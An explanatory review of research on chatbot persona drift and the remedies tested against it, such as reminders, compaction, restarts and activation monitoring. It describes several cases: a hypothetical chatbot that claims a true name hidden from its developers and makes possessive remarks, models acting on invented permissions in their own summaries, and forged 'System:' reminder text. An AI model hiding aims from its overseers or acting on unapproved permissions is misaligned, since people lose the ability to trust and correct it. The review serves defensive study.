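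Robinette and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B did slightly worse when they added an explanation of the mistake and a corrected reply than with the bare instruction. Gemma 7B did much worse on the security and forbidden-word rules, falling from 61 to 44 per cent in ten-turn conversations. The researchers attribute this to the repetition of forbidden words in the correction. This fits Wang's suspicion about warnings that quote the unwanted action, and supports using reminders that describe only the wanted behaviour, such as "answer plainly, as the assistant".

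### Goal reminders and a plateau

Reminders also helped in *Drift No More?*, the study in which drift levelled off. The models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. They measured drift as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which is zero when the two are identical and increases as they become less similar.

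Reminders reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent in three open-weight models. A judge model's rating of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The size of the effect is uncertain because another table in the paper shows divergence falling by about 30 per cent in one of these models, on a completely different scale.

The researchers argue that a restoring force keeps drift in check and that reminders lower the level at which it settles. To estimate that level, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next,

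change in *D* = *a* + *bD*,

where *D* is the divergence. The level at which the expected change is zero is −*a*/*b*. In a text-rewriting task, reminders lowered it from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version.

The negative slopes (*b*) don't show that a restoring force pulls a drifted model back. For the 70B model without reminders, *b* is about −1, which is what random readings around a fixed average would produce, since an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. The data therefore support a plateau, at least over eight turns.

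### A test on 1,200 conversations

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of reminders. The researchers wanted language models to stand in for students in tests of educational software, which works only if the simulated student stays in character. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with strong or moderate symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek played the friend. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 from each side. There were six conditions, four models and two levels of symptoms, with 25 repeats of each combination, for a total of 1,200 conversations.

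After every four messages, the same four models acted as judges and rated the student's latest behaviour on 18 items from an ADHD questionnaire. Each item has a score from 0 to 3, so the total ranges from 0 to 54. The judges did not see the persona description. Their ratings agreed closely, but the study had no human raters.

In one condition the researchers did nothing. In the others they inserted one of three texts:

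- the full persona description, about 160 words long;
- a two-sentence reminder to remember the persona in the system prompt;
- an instruction of two to four sentences, written for the occasion by another model, that named the behaviour to correct.

On the fixed schedule, the software inserted the first two texts after the 8th, 16th and 24th messages. On the adaptive schedule, it checked the score at five points and inserted a text only if the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its first value. The researchers tested the specific instruction only on the adaptive schedule. Every text arrived as a user message beginning with "System:", and the software removed it after one reply.

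| Condition | Insertions per conversation | Mean score, first to last | Reduction in later rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 5 (median) | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, adaptive | 4 (median) | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
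| Specific instruction, adaptive | 3 (median) | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

Every method slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The percentages compare the rates of decline after the eighth message, because no inserted text could have had an effect before then. From that point, the score fell by 2.4 points per check without any insertion and by 0.3 with specific instructions. The fitted rates imply that roughly 6 of the 7.7 points still lost with specific instructions were lost before the first instruction. Starting earlier might therefore have helped more than making the instructions stronger, though the study did not test this.

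The effect of a single insertion was short-lived. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between two checks when the full description was inserted between them, and fell by 5.2 when it was not. The second figure includes the steep initial decline, which exaggerates the contrast. In separate runs, using five insertions instead of three raised the final score only slightly.

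Adaptive timing did no better overall than the fixed schedule and used no fewer insertions. Leins and colleagues point out that this kind of trigger can act only after the model has drifted, whereas a schedule can act beforehand. Their threshold was also so low that the trigger fired most of the time. A stricter or earlier signal might do better, so the result doesn't rule out monitoring in general.

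The 87 per cent figure calls for more caution than the others. The model that wrote the specific instructions received the student's scores on the same 18 items that the judges used afterwards. It could instruct the student to fidget because the fidgeting score was low, which would raise the next score even if the character had become no more convincing. Part of the apparent drift may also be the conversation moving on, since a student who has already described the forgotten homework has less reason to bring it up again. Leins and colleagues call this comparison exploratory.

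The experiment only tested preserving an assigned student persona, so using it to predict how well reminders remove an unwanted persona is an inference. Removal might be easier because training already favours the default assistant, which made the student persona harder to maintain. It might be harder because a user may be attached to the new persona and encourage it, whereas the friend in the experiment only asked polite questions.

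### What repetition costs

Suppose a system prompt is 1,500 tokens long, or about 1,100 words, and the operator inserts it 20 times in a 60-turn conversation. If each copy stays in the context for only one reply, the model processes 20 × 1,500 = 30,000 extra tokens, but the context is never more than 1,500 tokens longer than it would be without them.

If the software keeps every copy in the transcript, the context ends up 30,000 tokens longer, and the model rereads the old copies at each later turn. It reads the copy from turn 3 58 times, the copy from turn 6 55 times, and the last copy once, for a total of 590 readings, or 885,000 tokens. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the model reads about a million tokens over the 60 turns from the conversation and its original system prompt. Keeping the copies would therefore add almost 90 per cent to that total, compared with about 3 per cent for temporary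 copies.

The bill can be lower in practice, because many providers store the processed form of text that hasn't changed since the previous request. Pydantic, which makes software for building AI agents, places temporary reminders after this stored text, so only the reminder has to be processed. Changing the system prompt at the start would force the provider to process the whole conversation again. Copies that stay where the operator first put them don't cause this problem, but they still take up room in the context.

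Temporary copies of the system prompt are the obvious choice for saving tokens. Leins and colleagues used them, and did not test whether keeping the copies in the transcript makes their effect last longer. The reply that follows a reminder stays in the transcript in either case, and the results of Robinette and colleagues suggest that a reply in the right character helps the next one stay in character.

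Besides using extra tokens, the repeated safety reminder that Miah and colleagues tested made the chatbot refuse many more harmless requests. A specific instruction also requires a second model to write it, and in the student experiment it required four judges as well.

### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

Anthropic has used a reminder of this kind in its consumer apps. In the system prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic told the model that it "may forget its instructions over long conversations" and that a set of reminders might appear inside special tags at the end of the user's message. The model was told to follow them if they were relevant and otherwise continue as normal. Willison (2026) dates the original version of that prompt to 15 October 2025. The reminder may be older, since Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a blog post narrated in the voice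 of a chatbot, implies that users had encountered it by the summer of 2025.

Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a Spanish-language page, contains two dated versions of a later prompt. The version of 24 November 2025 still has the line about forgetting. By 18 January 2026, Anthropic had replaced it with a statement that the reminder exists to help Claude remember its instructions. Both versions also list other reminders, on subjects such as ethics and cybersecurity, which Anthropic may send when a classifier flags a message or some other condition applies.

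These prompts describe the long-conversation reminder but don't include its text. The best-known account of the wording is *The Long Conversation Problem* by Fitzgerald, a critic who could read the reminder in the visible record of Claude's reasoning. One instruction was not to open by praising the user's idea: "It skips the flattery and responds directly." Others were to evaluate theories critically, to give honest feedback even when the user hoped for something else, and to avoid reinforcing beliefs that might be symptoms of mania or psychosis. These are sensible instructions for preventing the delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues documented.

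Fitzgerald complains that the reminder turned a collaborator into a critic in front of the user. It appeared whatever the subject, even in a discussion of the reminder itself, and the instruction to look for signs of mental illness made users feel watched. Fitzgerald quotes a user who found that every sufficiently long conversation became a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. The article is an opinion piece with a few anonymous reports, so it can't show how common this was. But it does describe a real problem with both turn caps and reminders triggered by length, which is that someone who has spent hours on sound work gets the same correction as someone in a spiral.

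The reminder's content may also have contributed. The system prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 include the line about mental illness almost word for word, but not the lines about flattery and critical evaluation. If users of those models received the text that Fitzgerald quotes, the reminder added new instructions partway through the conversation as well as repeating old ones, so a sudden change of manner would be unsurprising.

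Fitzgerald wants such safeguards to be invisible to users, but also wants users to consent to changes in behaviour. A hidden reminder would keep the conversation on topic, but users would still notice the change in tone and not know the reason for it. Anthropic's prompts don't include figures on how often the reminder appeared or whether it reduced drift.

### When the system prompt is the source

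Reinjection assumes that the system prompt describes the character the operator should want. Suppose a companion app's prompt reads, "You are Mara. You adore the user and hate it when they spend time with other people." Repeating this would strengthen the possessive persona, because the method doesn't distinguish good instructions from bad ones.

Without repetition of the system prompt, Mara might become milder over time, as the assigned characters did in the long dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues. This erosion would act as a safeguard, and repeating the prompt would remove it.

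The student experiment is the closest evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. Repeating the description kept the symptoms stronger for longer, and Leins and colleagues warn that such methods can preserve a profile that was wrong from the start. Their adaptive schedule also compared each score with the student's own first messages, so if Mara had been possessive from the beginning, it would have treated any improvement as drift and corrected it.

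The company that trains the model can avoid this by writing a reminder of its own that doesn't depend on the operator's prompt. It could leave Mara her name and her warmth but rule out claims of sentience and attempts to isolate the user. A direct test would give models a harmful and a harmless companion prompt, then compare repetition of the prompt with this fixed text over a long conversation. Leins and colleagues did not run that comparison, and neither did Li, Robinette or the researchers behind *Drift No More?*

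### When the reminder becomes part of the story

A reminder is only more text in the context, so the model can work it into the story. Suppose a chatbot has spent thirty turns playing a ship's computer whose makers are trying to silence it. The operator inserts, "Remember that you are a helpful assistant." A likely next line is, "There it is again, the voice they use to keep me quiet." Fiction about rebellious machines has many such scenes, so the reminder could even make the model more likely to continue the story.

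Nothing in a chat about homework would make the simulated student suspicious of a reminder from outside the conversation. Shnaidman's experiment on wrong answers is closer to the case of an entrenched persona, because the misleading history usually outweighed the correction. Fitzgerald describes conversations in which the model and the user began discussing the reminder itself, but these were ordinary work with Claude and didn't involve a changed persona.

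A reminder's effect probably depends on how it is delivered. Anyone can type "System:" at the start of a message, and Anthropic warns Claude that users can add tagged text that appears to come from the company. A model that trusts such text is easy to deceive, but one that distrusts it may ignore a real reminder. Anthropic tells Claude that its own reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions or ask it to act against its values, so Claude should be wary of tagged text that does. This works well against a forged message such as "you may now reveal your true self", but less well if the model has come to present hidden aims as its real values, because a genuine reminder then seems to conflict with them. The model also has to decide whether the reminder is relevant with the persona's whole story in its context.

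Researchers could test this by inserting the same reminder into the same transcript as part of the user's message, inside tags, or through a channel that users can't write to. They would then step outside the story and ask an ordinary question. They should also ask who is answering, since most of Fraile Navarro's apparently recovered agents no longer identified as the original persona. If the model works the reminder into the story, deleting the reminder after one reply keeps it out of later contexts, but the model's mocking reply stays in the transcript.

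## Summarizing, trimming and restarting the conversation

A reminder adds text to the context but leaves every earlier reply in place, including those in the new persona. An operator can instead change what the model reads by shortening the old conversation, deleting parts of it or starting again. Shnaidman's experiment on wrong answers gives a good reason to expect this to work better. Verbal corrections rarely restored clean behaviour, but replacing the misleading history with a neutral summary did so in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and question set, and removing it completely did so in all 14.

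A persona may behave differently from a factual answer. The summary was also close to a best case, because Shnaidman designed it to leave out the user's arguments for the wrong answer. An ordinary summary could keep those arguments.

### Four operations on one transcript

Compaction replaces earlier conversation with a shorter summary so the session can continue. Trimming deletes selected messages and keeps the rest word for word. The other two operations open a new session, one with a handover note about the old session and the other with nothing carried over.

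Suppose a user with a bad knee asks a chatbot to plan a four-day walk in Wales for £400, and it suggests a coastal route. In the second turn, the user asks the chatbot what it would like to be called, and it replies that its true name is Halden, which it hides from its developers. In the third turn, the user thanks Halden and asks where to stay. The chatbot lists three hostels and adds that nobody else knows it the way the user does. The user then asks what to pack.

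| Operation | What the model reads besides the system prompt and the packing question | How Halden could survive | What the user could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary | "The assistant revealed its true name, Halden" | The knee, the budget or the hostels |
| Trimming the second and third replies | The first reply and all the user's messages | The user's thanks to Halden | The hostels |
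| New session with a note | The note | The note mentions Halden, or Halden writes it | Anything missing from the note |
| New session, nothing carried over | Nothing | The user brings up the name again, or the product has stored it | The whole plan |

Compaction could even make the persona more prominent, because the name took up a small part of the original conversation but might fill one of three sentences in the summary. The word "revealed" also presents an invention as a fact, while "claimed" would leave it open to doubt. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) argues that when a summary makes it unclear who said what, a model is less able to treat an earlier statement as its own mistake and correct it.

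Trimming would remove the hostels along with the possessive remark, because the chatbot put both in the same message. Cutting only the remark would require a person or another model to edit the reply.

### Removing the model's own replies

The usual reason for deleting a model's replies is that they repeat its mistakes. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality that holds on average,

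*p*(correct | *U*, *A*) < *p*(correct | *U*),

where *U* is the user's messages so far and *A* is the assistant's earlier replies. If the assistant misreads the task early on, the misreading stays in *A* and pulls later answers towards it, even after the user has supplied enough information to correct it.

Huang and colleagues tested how much of *A* a chatbot needs. They had four models write the next reply in real multi-turn chats, using either the full history or a reduced version, then asked GPT-5 which reply was better. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced better replies than keeping the full text, partly because the models rehashed less of what they had already written. Removing the assistant's replies altogether lowered quality modestly, and removing the user's earlier messages as well lowered it substantially, although 36 per cent of the later requests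 made sense without any history.

Li and colleagues found that removing the assistant's replies helped because it removed their content, not because it shortened the context. In 264 of the conversations where they had replaced the replies with "Acknowledged", they also tested a version that repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Task scores rose by almost the same amount in both versions (0.068 against 0.069).

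Both studies measured the quality of answers. A one-sentence summary of Halden's second reply would probably still contain the name, and the user's messages would still address the chatbot by that name. It is also unclear how many replies an operator would have to remove. Li and colleagues often improved a failed conversation by replacing a single reply, but Shnaidman's models returned to normal only after every misleading turn was gone.

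### Compaction in real coding sessions

*ContextEcho* provides the most direct evidence on whether compaction resets a chatbot's manner. It uses 57 long sessions collected from 29 people who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and 42 included at least one compaction.

To measure drift without disturbing a session, the researchers copied its context at a chosen point, asked the model a question in the copy and discarded the copy. Their main set of five questions covers tastes and experiences, such as the model's favourite programming language and whether it gets tired of helping with bugs. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For example, disclaiming personal preferences scored 3, while simply naming Python as a favourite scored 0.

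The same model also answered after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. The measure of drift was

drift gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session.

A model that averaged 2.4 after filler and 1.7 after the session would have a gap of 0.7.

The researchers first tested 23 models from ten organizations on snapshots of one 9,643-step Claude Code session. The gap was at least 0.3 for 17 of the models. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.83, and neither a model's developer nor its use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the gap. Claude wrote the transcript, so the results for other companies' models show how readily they pick up another model's style, not how they would drift in their own sessions.

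To study compaction, the researchers used one model, Claude Sonnet 5, on all 57 sessions and compared its drift before and after each of 169 compactions. Drift changed by −0.03 on average (95 per cent confidence interval −0.074 to 0.019). The researchers had decided to treat any change within 0.08 of zero as not meaningful.

Two limitations weaken this null result. Sonnet 5's average gap was only 0.165, so there was little drift to remove, and a drop of 0.074 would have been almost half of it. In the session used for the 23 models, the researchers took each later snapshot 100 steps after the compaction. The agent had produced plenty of new text by then, so a brief reset could have worn off before the snapshot.

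The drift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly over a session, so it was not entrenchment, which would have built up. In a closer look at the start of one session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after a single step and Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th, while Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift in 1,500 steps. Shuffled text from the same session and text from an unrelated one produced about as much drift as the real history, so the models seem to have responded to the kind of text they were reading. If so, even a clean restart might do little to reduce the drift once the coding resumed.

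Newer models differ just as widely in how much they drift. In September 2026, the researchers measured a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, the largest in the study, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. When five models from different families scored Sonnet 5's answers, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and the combined estimate was 0.04. But the judges agreed that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Counts of hedging and expressive phrases, which don't require a judge, also showed a change in the main session.

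The researchers warn that they measured a style of response rather than an inner persona. Answers to questions such as "Who are you?" remained almost fully assistant-like. A coding agent that admits to liking Python is also very different from a chatbot that claims to have secret aims, so compaction might work better or worse on the chatbot.

### Restoring the style with one exchange

*ContextEcho* also tested a remedy that leaves the history intact. It adds an "anchor" of about 78 tokens, consisting of two short user messages with scripted replies. The first message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user. The second asks for command-line answers with no introduction and gives an example. With the anchor, nearly all the models scored close to 3.

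In tests on Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 without an insertion and 2.91 with the anchor. Placebo exchanges with the same structure but unrelated content, such as unit conversions, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the anchor's effect had nothing to do with the assistant persona. Stating the anchor's instructions both before and after the history, without the example, scored slightly higher than the anchor, at 2.99.

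The first message also comes close to giving the model the test answers. It denies that the model has aesthetic preferences, and one test question asks what kind of code the model finds most beautiful. A placebo helped about as much as the anchor on strict output formats that the anchor had not demonstrated. Models that had barely drifted also moved to the top of the scale, which is why the researchers describe the anchor as a general reset.

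The effect lasted, with Sonnet 5's scores still near the top after another 100 messages. In the student experiment, inserted text had only a brief effect, but the software deleted it after one reply, whereas the anchor stayed in the transcript. This is some evidence for keeping a reminder in the context, though the studies differ in many other ways. In particular, the anchor supported the model's default style, and nobody in the coding sessions was encouraging the model to keep the other style.

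### What a summary keeps, loses and adds

OpenAI's Codex compacts a conversation once it passes a set number of tokens. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how the software sends the whole conversation to a language model with a fixed instruction to summarize it, and notes that most popular agents do much the same. The instruction, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), calls for progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps, but gives no guidance on an assistant's claims about itself. A model might drop Halden as irrelevant to the walk, or record the name as something the user likes.

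Compaction should help the default persona in one way, by increasing the system prompt's share of the context. A 1,500-token system prompt followed by 60,000 tokens of conversation makes up about 2 per cent of the context. If a 2,000-token summary replaces the conversation, the system prompt makes up 43 per cent. This would counteract attention decay, but only until the conversation grows again.

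Summaries often leave out the user's rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether summaries keep side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task, such as asking before deleting emails. On one of its test sets, no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them. In coding tasks, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found about one of three rules missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Task scores barely changed, so someone checking only the work would not have noticed the missing rules.

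The loss of side constraints could be a serious problem for fiction, because "This is only a story" is an instruction about how to read everything that follows. If a summary includes the ship's computer hiding its true course from the crew but omits the agreement to play a game, the model writes its next reply without the text that marked the deception as fiction. Compaction might then turn a harmless game into a changed persona, although none of these studies tested that.

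Summaries can also add false information. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for invented permissions and restrictions in summaries that small open-weight models wrote for themselves during simulated office and coding tasks. On new versions of the test tasks, two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2 per cent of one model's summaries and 2.4 per cent of another's. False permissions appeared in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent.

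To test whether these sentences affected the models' actions, Chu reran each task from the moment of compaction with the sentence replaced by neutral filler. Removing a false approval that Chu had planted cut the forbidden action from 53 to 1 of 142 runs. Removing false approvals that the models had written themselves cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs in one analysis and from 17 to 11 of 48 in a later one. Invented restrictions had much less effect, and the main planned test of them found no significant difference.

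A sentence in a summary can thus control what a model does next, at least when the sentence concerns permission to act. A sentence like "The assistant's true name is Halden" might similarly affect how the model presents itself. In Chu's results, adding the correct permissions to the summary only partly overrode a planted false approval, which suggests that leaving such a sentence out is better than contradicting it.

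### Who writes the summary

If the Halden persona writes the summary, it may describe the conversation as Halden would. Using a separate model keeps the persona from writing the summary, though that model still has to read the old transcript.

A separate summarizer of this kind is practical. *SUMONE* (2026) presents one with only 2 billion parameters. An agent using it solved 59 per cent of the tasks on a software repair benchmark, compared with 63 per cent when the agent read its full history, and processed about a quarter as many input tokens. The agent also did better with this summarizer than when it summarized its own work, at a lower total cost.

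However, SUMONE's training favours summaries from which another model can reconstruct hidden parts of the transcript. A summary that mentions Halden would make the later messages easier to reconstruct, so this training could preserve the persona. An operator who wants to remove it would need a different instruction, such as one to record the user's goals, facts and preferences and omit any name, feelings or aims that the assistant has claimed. Chu found that a small change in wording can matter. When the system prompt explained where approval requirements came from, instead of just saying that some actions needed approval, invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent of summaries on new tasks.

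### When a new session brings the persona back

A new session doesn't help much if the software copies the old transcript into it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), models took over a simulated stock-trading task from GPT-4o-mini, which had strayed from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal when they worked alone, but they generally drifted further from it after reading GPT-4o-mini's history. GPT-5.1 still kept to the goal. The study concerned goals rather than character, but it shows that a model can continue drift that it didn't start.

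A persona can also return, less obviously, through stored memory. Some products save facts from old chats and insert them into new ones. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses memory to keep personas stable. Its software builds a digital imitation of a user, updates the imitation's personality profile from new conversations and periodically refreshes a stored description of it. In role-play lasting 100 turns, this kept characters more faithful than a fixed prompt did. If such a system stored the fact that the assistant calls itself Halden, each refresh would strengthen a persona that the operator was trying to remove.

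An operator could reduce this risk by recording each memory's source. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which memory software kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. The same review reports that when facts changed, memory systems that only added entries did worse than no memory, while withdrawing the outdated entries preserved accuracy. For Halden, this suggests deleting the stored name instead of adding a note that it was false.

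Even a clean restart removes only what the conversation added. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. The models described their training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as betrayal, although no prompt had suggested these stories. In 200 sessions of therapy and ordinary interviews, the researchers either kept the conversation history or asked each question in a fresh chat, then counted recurring themes such as shame, punishment and fear of replacement.

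Fresh chats reduced the number of themes only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance. The first answer, written with no history, already contained an average of 2.3 themes. But history did have an effect. The number of themes per answer rose by 0.044 a turn when the models could read their earlier answers and fell by 0.037 a turn across the fresh chats. For a persona like this one, restarting prevents some of the growth, but the persona can return with the next question of the same kind.

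### Checking who is speaking

An operator also needs to know whether any of these operations has worked. The agents that Fraile Navarro studied could sound normal without having recovered. They stopped answering as Paul because the software left out the system prompt's description of Paul when it resumed a session, though it kept the conversation history.

When the user's test message didn't mention Paul's name, none of 10 affected agents showed obvious confusion, but all 10 identified as Claude when asked directly. In another test, all 17 agents that had kept the full system prompt answered as Paul. Fraile Navarro tried putting the description back at the test message in 10 sessions, and it worked in all of them. In five other sessions, putting it back reversed the change within the same conversation.

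Fraile Navarro tested only one model family and one software setup, but an unwanted persona might persist unnoticed in the same way. For example, a chatbot might give a sensible packing list while still considering itself Halden. The operator can check for this by asking "who am I talking to right now?" in a copy of the session, as in *ContextEcho*. Given Fraile Navarro's finding, the operator should also confirm that the system prompt reaches the model after every restart, because the software may silently leave it out.

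### What users and operators lose

The main drawback of a restart is that it loses useful context. *ContextEcho* measured this by stopping a coding session at 25 points and asking three models for the next tool call, such as a command to open a file. Their calls matched the original ones more closely when the models had the real history than when they had equally long text from an unrelated session. For Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was 0.32 points when the recent work matched the next task and only 0.02 when it did not, so the task information was the useful part. The evidence is not strong, because many replies contained no usable call, and counting those as failures left the advantage significant for only one model.

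The operations also need extra computation. A model has to reread a 60,000-token conversation to compact it, but later turns then need much less computation. Summarizing every reply separately takes an extra model call per turn. Asking five test questions on a copy of that conversation means reading the context five times, or 300,000 tokens, unless the provider has stored the processed text. Deleting an old message means reprocessing everything after it.

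A restart can also make users feel that they are no longer talking to the same partner. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026) describes a workshop on robot personas in which participants thought a lasting identity depends on memory of earlier interactions. A user attached to Halden may therefore experience even a well-chosen deletion as a loss.

A handover note that the user can read and edit would make the change less abrupt. The operator could tell the user why the claims about Halden were removed, but keep that explanation out of the text the model reads. The user could still type the name back in, but would at least know why the chatbot had stopped using it.

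## Measuring the persona in a model's activations

All the defences described so far work on text, which can sound normal even when the persona has not recovered. Whoever runs the model can also examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token, and use them to estimate how far a reply is from the default assistant persona. This takes almost no extra computation, but interpreting the estimate is harder, because the readings can be similar when the model plays a dangerous character, plays an angel or replies sympathetically to a grieving user.

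### How to find a persona direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow the same recipe. They write one prompt that draws out a trait, such as evil, and an opposite prompt that suppresses it, then collect the model's answers under both. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fall short on either. They average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, and subtract:

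*v* = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

To measure a new reply, software averages the reply's activations into a single list *h* and computes the projection

*p* = (*h* · *v*) ÷ |*v*|,

where *h* · *v* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |*v*| is the length of *v*.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a model's activations average (6, 3) over its ordinary assistant replies and (2, 0) over its replies as various characters. The difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5 and points towards the assistant average. The projection of the assistant average onto this direction is (6 × 4 + 3 × 3) ÷ 5 = 6.6, and that of the character average is 1.6. A new reply at (5, 2) has a projection of 5.2, close to the assistant average. If a reply ten turns later is at (3, 0), its projection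 is 2.4, most of the way to the character average.

A reply at (0, 4) also has a projection of 2.4. It is as far from the reply at (3, 0) as the assistant average is from the character average, but the projection discards this difference because it is entirely at right angles to *v*.

Chen and colleagues began with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) in two small open-weight models. They used these vectors to predict and control personality changes caused by further training, as *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) recounts. Others soon extended the method. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) builds a vector for altruism, and *PERSONA* (2026) combines vectors for five broad personality dimensions in proportions it predicts anew at each turn.

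Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when these directions form. In the open model OLMo-3 7B, they could extract vectors after 0.22 per cent of pre-training that still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. This supports the view that post-training selects among characters the model has already learned. But the early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction. An operator should therefore extract a monitor's vectors from the exact model being monitored.

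### Building the Assistant Axis

A trait vector is useful only if someone thought of the trait in advance, but a chatbot can depart from its usual character in ways nobody anticipated. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters in general.

They wrote five system prompts for each of their 275 roles and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. One question asked how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model labelled each reply as fully in role, partly in role or not in role, and the researchers dropped the last group. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining replies to get a vector for each role. For the default assistant they collected another 1,200 replies to the same questions, with a neutral system prompt or none. They then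 defined

Assistant Axis = default assistant vector − mean of the fully role-played vectors.

A separate analysis by Lu and colleagues supports the choice of a single axis. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles. In all three models, the direction with the most variation ran from bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant near the evaluator end. At the middle layer, this direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71. Pushing activations along the Assistant Axis also changed how readily the models took on other identities.

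But persona accounts for only a modest part of the variation in activations. In replies from ordinary chats, the directions that distinguish roles explained 19 to 34 per cent of it. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the reply.

### Fifteen turns on four subjects

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions on the axis during simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject, they invented five users and gave each user 20 topics, which made 100 conversations per subject, each with up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users, and the tested models had no system prompt.

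Writing conversations, like the coding ones described earlier, stayed within the assistant's normal range, while therapy-like and philosophical ones moved much further away. The pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, so it is unlikely to be specific to one pairing of model and simulated user.

The published curves are averages, so they don't show whether a monitor could give early warning. A smooth decline could come from 100 conversations that each slide gradually, which a monitor could catch early, or from conversations that jump suddenly at different turns, which it could not. A low reading also shows that the model has drifted, but not that it is entrenched. Since the latest user message predicts most of the model's position, the reading might recover after the next ordinary question. An operator could check this by running the fixed-message test described earlier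 and recording the readings as well as the replies.

The differences between topics make it hard to choose an alarm limit. A single limit would trigger far more alarms in conversations about grief than in conversations about programming, even when the chatbot is behaving well. A separate limit for each topic would correct this, but it would give one of the most permissive limits to conversations about AI consciousness, where a real change of persona seems more likely.

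A monitor should also read only the chatbot's own tokens. Beckmann and Butlin tested this with Qwen 3 32B, on a conversation in which the model comes to describe itself as conscious. They ran it once normally and once while holding the model's replies near the assistant end of the axis. The readings on the user's messages were nearly identical in both runs, so they seem to reflect the user rather than the model's current persona.

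In a second small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited only the stored activations for the chatbot's earlier replies in such a conversation, leaving the text unchanged. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it. This is preliminary work on one model, but it is unusually direct evidence that a model's own earlier replies help sustain a persona.

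### Angels, demons and false alarms

A reading far from the assistant is a weak predictor of harm. In the role experiment described earlier, the opening reply's position had correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 with later harmful answers, so it accounted for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The character also mattered. The harmless angel and the dangerous demon had similar readings, like the replies at (3, 0) and (0, 4) in the example above.

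Readings close to the assistant were more informative, because they very rarely preceded a harmful answer. The axis may therefore be better for ruling out harmful conversations than for identifying them. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 conversations have low readings, mostly because they involve stories, grief or philosophy, and that 100 of those 5,000, and none of the others, contain a persona that needs correcting. If the operator treated every low reading as an alarm, only 2 per cent of the alarms would be right. But the operator could rule out the other 95,000 conversations with very little computation, and run a slower text classifier on the 5,000.

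However, this arrangement would select many of the most intimate conversations for closer reading. A less intrusive option is to project the same activations onto a second direction, such as the evil vector, which might separate demon personas from angel personas without anyone reading the text. Lu and colleagues did not report testing this combination as a monitor for long conversations.

### Directions whose meaning changes

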